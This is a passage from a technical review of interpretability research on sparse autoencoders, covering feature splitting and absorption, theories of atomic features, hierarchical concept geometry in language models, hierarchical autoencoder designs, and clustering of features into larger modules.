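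In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. By adding novel features and swapping similar ones, Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and the reconstruction improved on average as they did.

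This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Smallest features could still exist, because a small dictionary may lack room for them all. But some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as if the larger dictionary had combined concepts instead of dividing them, and this is harder to reconcile with the existence of smallest features.

Leask and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. If the directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, a blue square is the vector blue + square. Separate features describe it with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature points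 along (blue + square)/√2 and describes it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the autoencoder's sparsity penalty is lower for the second. A larger dictionary can therefore contain features that cover fewer cases but are made of more parts.

### Breaking features into parts

To look for such parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 feature directions in the first one's GPT-2 dictionary from a dictionary of 2,304 parts. It used about four parts per feature on average.

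A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A feature for rugby included parts for sports, for Ireland and for words that begin with R. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each part with the nearest feature from that dictionary made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

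The parts explain only 55% of the variation among the feature directions. The quiz is also fairly easy, since the four wrong answers were random features, so a hint such as "sports" would often be enough to pick the right one. Neither measure shows that GPT-2 uses the parts separately. The Einstein direction might contain a "German" part because later layers use it, or only because the directions for German things lie close together.

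Still, the breakdowns are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large dictionary contains only indivisible features. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied two language models and did not examine the largest dictionaries.

### Absorption

When one concept implies another, the preference for few active features also causes what *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls absorption. A feature that seems to stand for the general concept doesn't fire on some examples of it, because a more specific feature fires instead.

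Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption on artificial data, with four known features at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then let the second feature occur only when the first did, as "short" can occur only when a word starts with S. The autoencoder learned one feature for the first concept that switched off whenever the second was present, and another whose direction was the sum of the two original directions. The reconstruction stayed exact and fewer features were active, as with the blue square. They also prove that absorption lowers the autoencoder's loss in this setting.

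To find it in real language models, they used spelling, because anyone can check which letter a word begins with. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words, trained a linear probe to find the direction in the residual stream that indicated each letter, and looked for matching features in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features that Google DeepMind had published.

One feature in an early layer looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means catching every true case with no false alarms. But it did not fire on the word "short", which the model could spell. A feature for "short" fired instead. That feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction to the residual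 stream.

The researchers confirmed this by switching off individual features. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So for this word, the model got the first letter from a feature that people would label "short".

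Chanin and colleagues also found ordinary splitting. One dictionary had two features for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. This does little harm, because the two features together still cover the concept and their labels are clear. Absorption, by contrast, leaves exceptions that can't be predicted from the feature's label.

It occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some trained on two other language models, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. Allowing more active features, however, made the first-letter features fire on many wrong words. The measured rate is probably too low, since the test requires the general feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to dominate. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved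 the spelling information to another token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still applies the first-letter tests, using them on an autoencoder designed to learn hierarchies.

### A theory of atomic features

The strongest argument for smallest features comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They start from a postulate about how a model represents a text x:

f(x) = Az(x)

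Here f(x) is the model's vector for the text. Each column of A is the direction of one atomic feature, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. As in superposition, there may be more features than dimensions, but at most K features are active for any one text. The directions must also be distinct enough that no small combination of them nearly cancels out, so that f(x) determines z(x).

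Their uniqueness theorem restricts which other dictionaries can describe every text exactly. If another dictionary does so and is no larger, and it never needs more than K active features, it must be the same dictionary in a different order. The same is true of a dictionary with a limit lower than K, whatever its size. A smaller dictionary is possible only if some texts need at least 2K active features.

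The theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because it assumes rich data, in which every set of K features occurs together with strengths that vary freely. In the example, blue and square always have equal strength, so one direction can represent both. The nine combined features can therefore describe each picture with one active feature, while the six basic features need two. If one picture had blue at 1 and square at ½ and another had the reverse, a single "blue square" direction could not describe both pictures.

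The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary, but actual autoencoders are too small and make errors. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a recovery principle. An autoencoder with m features, a suitable limit on active features and a nearly optimal loss recovers the most common atoms in its training data. More exactly, it recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C·T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms qualify. The guarantee is modest. If the frequencies fall off as the inverse square of an atom's rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. In simulations with known atoms, autoencoders recovered a much larger share than this.

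The ordinary version of the principle requires that each of any two atoms sometimes occurs without the other, which rules out hierarchies. A further theorem covers parents and children, such as "pet" and "cat". It shows that a large enough dictionary contains a feature that is active whenever the parent is and, for each child, a feature that is active whenever that child is. The apparent conflict with absorption comes from different assumptions. The theorem again assumes that strengths vary, whereas Chanin and colleagues' artificial features always had strength 1. Suppose "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has strength ½. A feature with the direction pet + cat can supply ½ of both, which leaves ½ of "pet" for another feature to supply. Two features are active with or without absorption, so absorption does not reduce the number. Which assumption suits a language model better may depend on the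 concept. A word either begins with S or does not, so the strengths of "short" and "starts with S" may not vary independently.

### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many features of a small dictionary should persist in every larger one, that dictionaries trained on different texts should share their common features, and that general features that disappear through splitting should come back as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. For each model, they trained nine dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million text vectors. The smaller dictionaries could use at most 32 features per text, and this limit rose in steps to 128 for the two largest.

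At a dictionary size of 4,096, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model had a match in every larger dictionary. The figures were lower at the other two sizes the paper reports, with 59% and 51% at size 512 and 48% and 39% at size 32,768. More common features were generally more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But the theorem leaves the constant C open, so it can't be used to predict these percentages.

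A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is low enough to match an atom with an even mixture of two atoms, since the direction (blue + square)/√2 has a similarity of 0.707 to blue. Peng and colleagues also compared when features were active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. This test is harder for a mixture to pass. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common, the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5. By this measure, 60% and 66% of the features at size 4,096 persisted, so mixtures of this kind probably do not explain most of the result.

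Random variation in training matters more in large dictionaries. For the Gemini model, two dictionaries of size 4,096 that differed only in their random starting point shared 87% of their directions. At size 32,768, they shared 54%. The theory can explain the unshared directions at the larger size as the result of atoms too rare for a dictionary of that size to recover reliably, but this explanation does little to show which of those features are real.

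For the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, shared at most 15% and usually almost none. The comparison shows that similar data alone do not guarantee similar directions. However, principal components are a weak baseline because they are sensitive to the choice of data, and some pairs compared a dictionary trained on the full collection with one trained on part of it.

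To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used categories with known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category they looked for the single feature that identified it best. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries.

The clearest example is the Gemini model's feature for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words that activated it for each of four pairs of opening letters.

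| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate features had taken over most words in "ab", "ap" and "as", so the general feature had nearly disappeared. At 131,072, both the general feature and the specific ones were present. The general feature would not have returned if features always kept splitting as the dictionary grew.

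But the largest dictionary could also use four times as many features per text. When the researchers gave smaller dictionaries the same limit of 128 features per text, the dip vanished. The general feature had disappeared because the limit was too tight, so its return is not evidence that size alone brings general features back. Peng and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues both trace the loss to the pressure for few active features, but they disagree about the remedy. Chanin and colleagues found that no setting they tried removed absorption, while Peng and colleagues expect general features to survive if researchers increase the size and choose the limit well.

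### Atoms and molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by analogy with chemistry. A small dictionary learns "molecules", directions that mix several atoms. Suppose a network has atoms for pet, cat and dog, and every text is about either a pet cat (pet + cat) or a pet dog (pet + dog).

| Features available | Directions learned | Active for a pet cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | the only feature |
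| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | pet + cat |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | pet and cat |

With one feature, the dictionary detects pets but does not distinguish cats from dogs. With two, it reconstructs both kinds of text exactly but has no feature for pets in general. With three, it can have the general feature and both specific ones if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, the best solution is still two features that each mix the general concept with a specific one, however large the dictionary is.

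The same account applies to some features that respond to several things. In the dictionary of 4,096, a feature for "transform" also responded to a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers films. The researchers described its direction as a mixture of features from the largest dictionary, each of which responded to a narrower range of text. The biggest component was a feature for the word "transform", and smaller ones included features for the film franchise, electrical transformers and the idea of change. Leask and colleagues' Einstein feature could likewise be a molecule, made from general atoms and perhaps one for Einstein.

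Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the largest dictionary is only a stand-in for the atoms. There is no evidence that its features would stay whole in a dictionary ten times the size. At size 131,072, only about 11,000 features (8%) matched between the two embedding models. The theorem does not require different models to share atoms, but more matches would have been independent evidence that the features are not specific to one training run.

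An embedding also leaves out most of what makes a feature part of a computation, because it is the model's final output and no later layer uses it. Researchers can check whether a direction recurs and whether people can describe it, but they cannot test whether switching it off changes another feature. Leask and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues studied residual streams, which allow such tests, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. The most informative experiment would train much larger dictionaries on a language model, with a range of limits on active features, and repeat the test on "short". If the theory is right, the general feature for S should begin to fire on that word, and switching it off should change the model's answer.

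### Dictionary size and scale

Neither side of this dispute supports treating a small dictionary as a coarse description of a network and a large one as a fine description. If Leask and colleagues are right, a large dictionary may describe a network with bigger compounds, such as Einstein, where a small one has the simpler parts. If Peng and colleagues are right, some features of a small dictionary are accurate atoms, and others are mixtures that form because the dictionary has too little room. Its general features are not made of the specific ones, since "pet" is an atom alongside "cat" and "dog".

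The two views imply different ways to look for larger units. If atoms exist, researchers could fix one large dictionary and test which groups of its features act together on later layers. If not, they would have to repeat each grouping at several dictionary sizes, because the features in a group could be artifacts of the chosen size.

The pet example suggests a way to make the question depend less on the dictionary. Suppose that the three atoms are at right angles to each other and that a later neuron's weights point along the "pet" direction. In the dictionary with three features, the neuron responds only to "pet". In the dictionary with two, pet + cat and pet + dog, it gives both features the same weight, so it responds only to their total. The neuron computes the same thing in both cases, although "pet" is a single feature in one dictionary and the sum of a group in the other. Whether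 the neuron responds to the difference between cats and dogs depends on the network's weights, not on the dictionary.

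## General and specific concepts: whether hierarchies of features hold up

The pet example assumed that a network has one direction for pets in general and others for what makes a pet a cat or a dog. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) found something close to this arrangement in the last layer of real language models. Such hierarchies are the most familiar way to arrange concepts from small to large, which makes them a natural place to look for units at several scales.

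### The geometry of categories

At its last step, a language model compares its final vector ℓ with a stored vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is

P(y) = exp(ℓ·g(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ·g(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding a vector v to ℓ therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Park and colleagues started from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour "dog" over "cat", because then it would partly be a vector for dogs. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. From this requirement they prove that a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child and the parent:

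animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

For example, the vectors could be animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and bird = (1, 0, 1). Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of ½ because they share the animal part. The step from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1), which is at right angles to the animal vector, so it changes the kind of animal without making the output any less about animals. A set of four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, forms the corners of a tetrahedron.

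To test this, the researchers took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and got the vectors for their words from Gemma-2B. They first rescaled the space so that the vocabulary varied equally in every direction. When they estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, the remaining words' dot products with it were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own was also close to 0. LLaMA-3-8B gave largely similar results.

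*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that these right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. The method can also produce the pattern from unrelated words. For example, suppose six words have vectors of length 1 that are at right angles to each other. If the parent is the average of all six and the child is the average of three of them, then parent·parent and child·parent both equal 1/6. The parent is therefore exactly at right angles to child − parent, whatever the words mean.

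Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new ones. The researchers shuffled the vectors among the words and estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the cosines for the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2, so the pattern does depend on what the words mean.

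Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the vector that leads from plants to animals. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 and changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the mammal–reptile changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs of words did shift. The calculation uses only the final vectors, so it cannot show whether earlier layers use the hierarchy.

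### An explanation from word counts

The same geometry can arise without any computation on categories. Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text (*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*). They studied word2vec, an older method that uses these co-occurrences to give each word a single fixed vector.

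Four words are enough to show the idea. Suppose that bird, fish, flower and tree each have a co-occurrence score of 1 with themselves, s with the other word of their own kind, and t with words of the other kind, where s is greater than t. The table of scores then has these main patterns (its eigenvectors):

| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | Size (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + s + 2t |
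| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 + s − 2t |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 − s |

Because s is greater than t, the split between animals and plants is larger than the splits within each kind. Word2vec builds its vectors from the largest patterns, so broad distinctions come before fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove this for larger trees and find the predicted order in word2vec and the token vectors of Gemma-2B.

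They then built artificial vectors using only a curve of how co-occurrence declines with distance in WordNet. These vectors also approximately passed Park and colleagues' test. Hierarchical geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies. This result does not show that Gemma lacks one, since the theory does not cover how transformers learn, and a model could use a pattern that word statistics created.

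### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

The geometry also helps explain absorption. A feature for the whole mammal vector, (1, 1, 0), already contains the animal part, so the animal feature can stay off. Park and colleagues suggested that dictionaries should instead separate "animal" from "mammal − animal". Two later designs try to preserve general features in different ways.

One is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and trained several nested dictionaries at once. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

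L(x) = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ features only. The early features have to describe every input without help from the later ones.

Suppose that the smallest dictionary has one feature, and that pet, cat and dog are directions of length 1 at right angles. If the pet feature is off for a pet cat, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the feature is on, the error is 1, so the loss discourages absorption. However, when every pet is a cat or a dog and both are equally common, a feature for the mixture 2 pet + cat + dog lowers the error further, to ½. Nesting therefore shifts general features towards an average of their children, though this effect is weaker when there are many children and none is common.

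In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, that feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 kept both the general feature and the one for Lily. On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka dictionary with 40 features active on average had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. Its reconstructions explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

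*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) introduces a variant that nests the sparsity instead of the dictionary. The variant reconstructs each input several times, first from only the most active features and then from progressively more.

The other design puts the hierarchy into the architecture. In Muchane, Richardson and colleagues' *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each general feature has its own small specialist dictionary, which runs only when the general feature is active:

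x̂ = Σⱼ [zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx)]

The sum is over the active general features, where feature j has strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ. For each one, Vⱼ compresses the input into a few dimensions, the specialist dictionary SAEⱼ selects one child feature, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the original dimensions. This follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

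Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical autoencoder on a billion residual-stream vectors from Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder with as many top-level features, showed less absorption, and was more consistent across languages. To measure consistency, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. On a scale from 0 to 16, the mismatch between English and French was 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

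The published examples are looser than a taxonomy, because the child features are related to their parents but are not kinds of them. A feature for marriage has children for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford. Each child appears with its parent, but this is not evidence about Gemma because the architecture requires it.

### Seven requirements

These designs are hard to compare because each came with its own tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposed seven requirements for any hierarchy of general and specific features, and a way to measure each one without human labels. In the table, p is a parent, c is a child, and a is the strength of a feature on an image.

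| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' most typical images |
| A child implies its parent | P(p active given c active) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_p ≥ a_c given both active) |
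| Parents usually appear in a specific form | P(at least one child active given p active) |
| Parents and children strengthen together | Rank correlation of a_p with the strongest child, when any child is active |

The first measure, which the second also uses, is a weighted average over pairs of images:

s(f) = Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(i, j) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the feature's strength on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sim is the cosine similarity between the two images' vectors. A feature for tennis rackets should score higher than one for sport, because pictures of rackets resemble one another more than pictures of sport do.

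Grandien and colleagues compared six autoencoders, each with about 6,140 features. Four were a standard autoencoder, the two Matryoshka types, and Muchane and colleagues' explicit hierarchy. The fifth divides its features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth, from Costa, Fel and colleagues' *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), uses matching pursuit, which repeatedly chooses one feature and subtracts its contribution from what is left.

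They trained all six on the outputs of three systems that turn images into vectors. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The third was Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, they used the residual stream at each image patch.

Only the explicit hierarchy specifies which features are parents. For the others, the researchers drew a link from p to c if p was active on at least 90% of c's total activity:

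Σ a_c (images where both are active) / Σ a_c (images where c is active) ≥ 0.9

They dropped very rare features, small isolated groups, and features with too many children, which were often active on almost everything. They also removed any direct link that duplicated a longer path. The threshold selects pairs in which the child implies the parent, which largely guarantees a high score on that requirement, so the other requirements are more informative.

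### Shallow hierarchies

The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Level 1 contains the most general features.

| Autoencoder | Features in graph | Maximum depth | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3.67 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| Explicit hierarchy | 6,137 | 2.00 | 0 |
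| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

Most of the hierarchies have essentially two levels. Matching pursuit produces no graph, probably because subtracting a feature's contribution makes a similar feature less likely to be chosen next. The standard autoencoder does surprisingly well, given that it isn't designed to learn a hierarchy. About a third of its features fit into the graph, child features are usually more specific than their parents, and siblings tend to be related.

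Nested sparsity produces a deeper hierarchy, but only about four features reach the maximum, level 6. Features at level 2 are clearly more specific than those at level 1, but specificity changes little at deeper levels. About 1,700 features are active together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activate either one, so some of the depth may come from near-duplicates.

The features in the explicit hierarchy co-activate consistently, but the hierarchy has almost no meaning. The images for its child features were hardly more alike than random images, and less alike than the images for their parents. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to either. This conflicts with Muchane and colleagues' examples from text, but the two experiments also differ in dictionary size. Grandien and colleagues used 361 general features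 with 16 children each, whereas Muchane and colleagues' examples come from dictionaries with thousands of general features. The failure might therefore be specific to small dictionaries or to images. Muchane and colleagues checked the children's meanings by looking at examples, which is weaker evidence than a score over all of them.

### Soft absorption

Even when parent and child are both active, the child can weaken the parent. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It could happen in the pet example if the autoencoder's cat feature instead had the direction cat + ½ pet. For an input containing pet at strength 1 and cat at strength c, the cat feature would supply c/2 of the pet direction, leaving 1 − c/2 for the pet feature.

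| Strength of cat | Strength of the pet feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ¾ |
| 1 | ½ |

The input is equally about a pet in every row, but the pet feature's activation falls by half. A test that only checks whether the feature is on would miss this drop. If the cat feature's direction were cat + pet, the pet feature's activation would fall to 0 in the last row, which is ordinary absorption.

On average, parents and children strengthened together in every kind of autoencoder that produced a graph, but each kind also had many groups in which the parent weakened as its strongest child grew. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not remove soft absorption, which also occurred in the explicit hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues suggest that training may need to allow more active features. They don't expect the parent to be stronger than the child in every image, since a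 model can reasonably assign more confidence to the presence of an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken.

### Pools, angels and other relatives

The nested-sparsity autoencoder trained on CLIP has a general feature for "pool". Its child features respond to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards feature has two children of its own. A billiards table looks nothing like a swimming pool, but CLIP learned from text as well as images, and English uses "pool" for both. The hierarchy accurately reflects what CLIP groups together, but it is wrong as a taxonomy of things. Another general feature covers birds and includes angels, presumably because of their wings.

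The automatic measures can't distinguish a category from a shared word, because they calculate similarity from the same kind of vectors used to build the pools. They do work on a good taxonomy. When Grandien and colleagues applied them to ImageNet's own categories, the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. The ranking of the autoencoders also changed little when the researchers varied the 90% threshold. Still, they recommend human inspection alongside the scores, and they acknowledge that a graph built only from co-activation may not be best for every autoencoder.

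Tests on language models cover much less. Bussmann and colleagues and Muchane and colleagues measured absorption using first letters, and a method that works for "starts with S" may not work for "animal". Peng and colleagues came closer to testing concepts like "animal" by using cities and species, but they looked for one feature per category and did not score the links between features. No one has yet applied all seven requirements to text, which Grandien and colleagues leave to later work.

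### "Is a kind of" and "is computed from"

Suppose that a dictionary met all seven requirements. Its features could still fail to interact. Consider three networks that each have a feature for dogs and one for animals, and that label every photograph correctly. The first works out "animal" from its features for dogs, cats and birds. The second detects an animal first, and then uses that together with the shape of the snout to detect a dog. The third computes both features separately from earlier ones. Here is what happens on a photograph of a dog when someone switches off one of the two features:

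| Network | "Dog" switched off | "Animal" switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Animal computed from dog | Animal disappears | Dog remains |
| Dog computed from animal | Animal remains | Dog disappears |
| Computed separately | Animal remains | Dog remains |

In all three networks, "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, so a graph built from co-activation would have the same link for each. But "dog" influences "animal" in the first network, "animal" influences "dog" in the second, and neither influences the other in the third. Word2vec is an extreme case of the third kind. Its vectors have the geometry of a hierarchy, but they are entries in a table and don't act on one another.

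The seven requirements also do not establish whether "dog" is a coarse unit, because they do not test whether later layers respond the same way to every breed.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) come closer to the model's computation. They fit a linear map from a child concept's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one, for instance from Babe Ruth to "baseball player". The model may not compute the parent this way even if the map predicts it, just as a probe can find a dog's head one layer before the network has a feature for it. They therefore separate recovering or steering the parent from a stronger causal test of whether an edit is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, an edit that turned Babe Ruth into a painter should also stop the model from treating him as an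 athlete, but not from treating him as a person.

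## Whether features form larger modules

A language model might use features for brackets, loops and variable names when it reads a computer program, though none of these features is a more specific version of another. If they depend on one another more than on the rest of the network, they form a module. Researchers sometimes group features by hand to explain a model's answer to a single prompt, but the features in a module should depend on one another across many prompts.

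In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in Gemma 2 2B at three scales, which they playfully named after atoms, brains and galaxies. Only the brain scale, the middle one, concerns anything like a module.

### Parallelograms, lobes and a cloud

The smallest structures involve four concepts. If man, woman, king and queen form a parallelogram, then

woman − man ≈ queen − king

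and adding the same vector turns any male word into its female counterpart. In a trapezoid, the two differences are parallel but not equally long. Li and colleagues calculated the differences between pairs of feature directions and grouped the similar ones, expecting a group for each relation, such as country to capital. They found mostly noise.

They then examined the residual stream of an early layer instead of the dictionary, using pairs of words with known relations. The parallelograms were poor here too, partly because the largest pattern among the differences followed word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than "Vienna" or "Bern". After the researchers removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, pairs with the same relation formed tight clusters. However, this method chooses the directions that best separate groups the researcher has already labelled, so some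 tightening is guaranteed. Without a comparison to randomly labelled pairs, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. The result also concerns activations, so it is not evidence of parallelograms among dictionary features.

For the middle scale, Li and colleagues used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the residual stream at layer 12, of which 41 were active on an average token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features fired in each block. For every pair of features, they then measured how much the two tended to share blocks. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient:

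φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a·a′·b·b′)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fired, m₀₀ the number in which neither did, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one did. The first feature fired in a blocks and did not fire in the other a′, and the second fired in b blocks and did not fire in the other b′. If each feature fires in 20 of 100 blocks and they share 15, φ is about 0.69. If they share 4, the number expected by chance, φ is 0.

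Li and colleagues used these values to cluster the features into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for chat and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers.

The researchers then divided the same features again, using only the cosine similarity between their directions. Each feature now had one label based on when it fires and another based on its direction. The mutual information between the two sets of labels, corrected for chance agreement, was 954 standard deviations above the value for shuffled labels. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On the fifth of the features held back for testing, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

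Features that fire in the same documents therefore tend to point in similar directions. These figures rule out luck, but the association could still be weak, because with 16,000 features even a weak one can be many standard deviations from chance. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Nava and Wyart found that word co-occurrence alone can produce the geometry of a hierarchy, and it might produce lobes too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms.

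At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated each feature's direction as a point and measured the shape of the whole cloud. They compared it with a cloud equally wide in every direction. In the real cloud, variance fell roughly as a power of rank from the widest direction to the hundredth widest. At layer 12 the exponent was −0.47, so the hundredth direction has about 11% of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24 the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, so it has about a third. They also report that the points are most clustered in the middle layers. The evidence for this is unclear, because they define a score that rises with clustering and then describe it as reduced in those layers.

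The same model has structure at several scales, but the pattern changes from parallelograms at the smallest scale to lobes at the next and a cloud at the largest. The power law comes closest to self-similarity, since power laws have no characteristic size, and the researchers describe the cloud as a "fractal cucumber". But the power law describes the cloud's widths, not how features or groups of features affect one another.

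### What firing together and lying close can show

Li and colleagues suggest that features which fire together and point in similar directions may be worth studying as groups, and they ask whether single features are the most natural units. Their measurements cannot answer that question. All the features in the lobes come from one layer, so none of them can act on another during a single pass through the model. Two features can also be active in all the same blocks of text without ever being active on the same token. A feature for brackets and one for loops would be in the same lobe simply because programs contain both.

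Similar directions are somewhat better evidence of a shared role, because later neurons respond to directions. But later neurons can still distinguish features whose directions are close. Suppose two features have the directions (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A later neuron that reads only the first coordinate receives 0.95 from either feature, so it responds to their total. A neuron that reads only the second coordinate receives 0.32 from one feature and −0.32 from the other, so it responds to their difference. Grouping the two features into one coarse unit therefore works well for the first neuron but badly for the second.

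In older work on image classifiers, Filan and colleagues started from the connections instead, clustering neurons by their weights. This work bears on Voss and colleagues' question of whether networks have organs. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with copies whose trained weights had been shuffled within each layer. The trained networks were often easier to divide into clusters than the shuffled copies, so the mere presence of some large weights did not explain the clusters.

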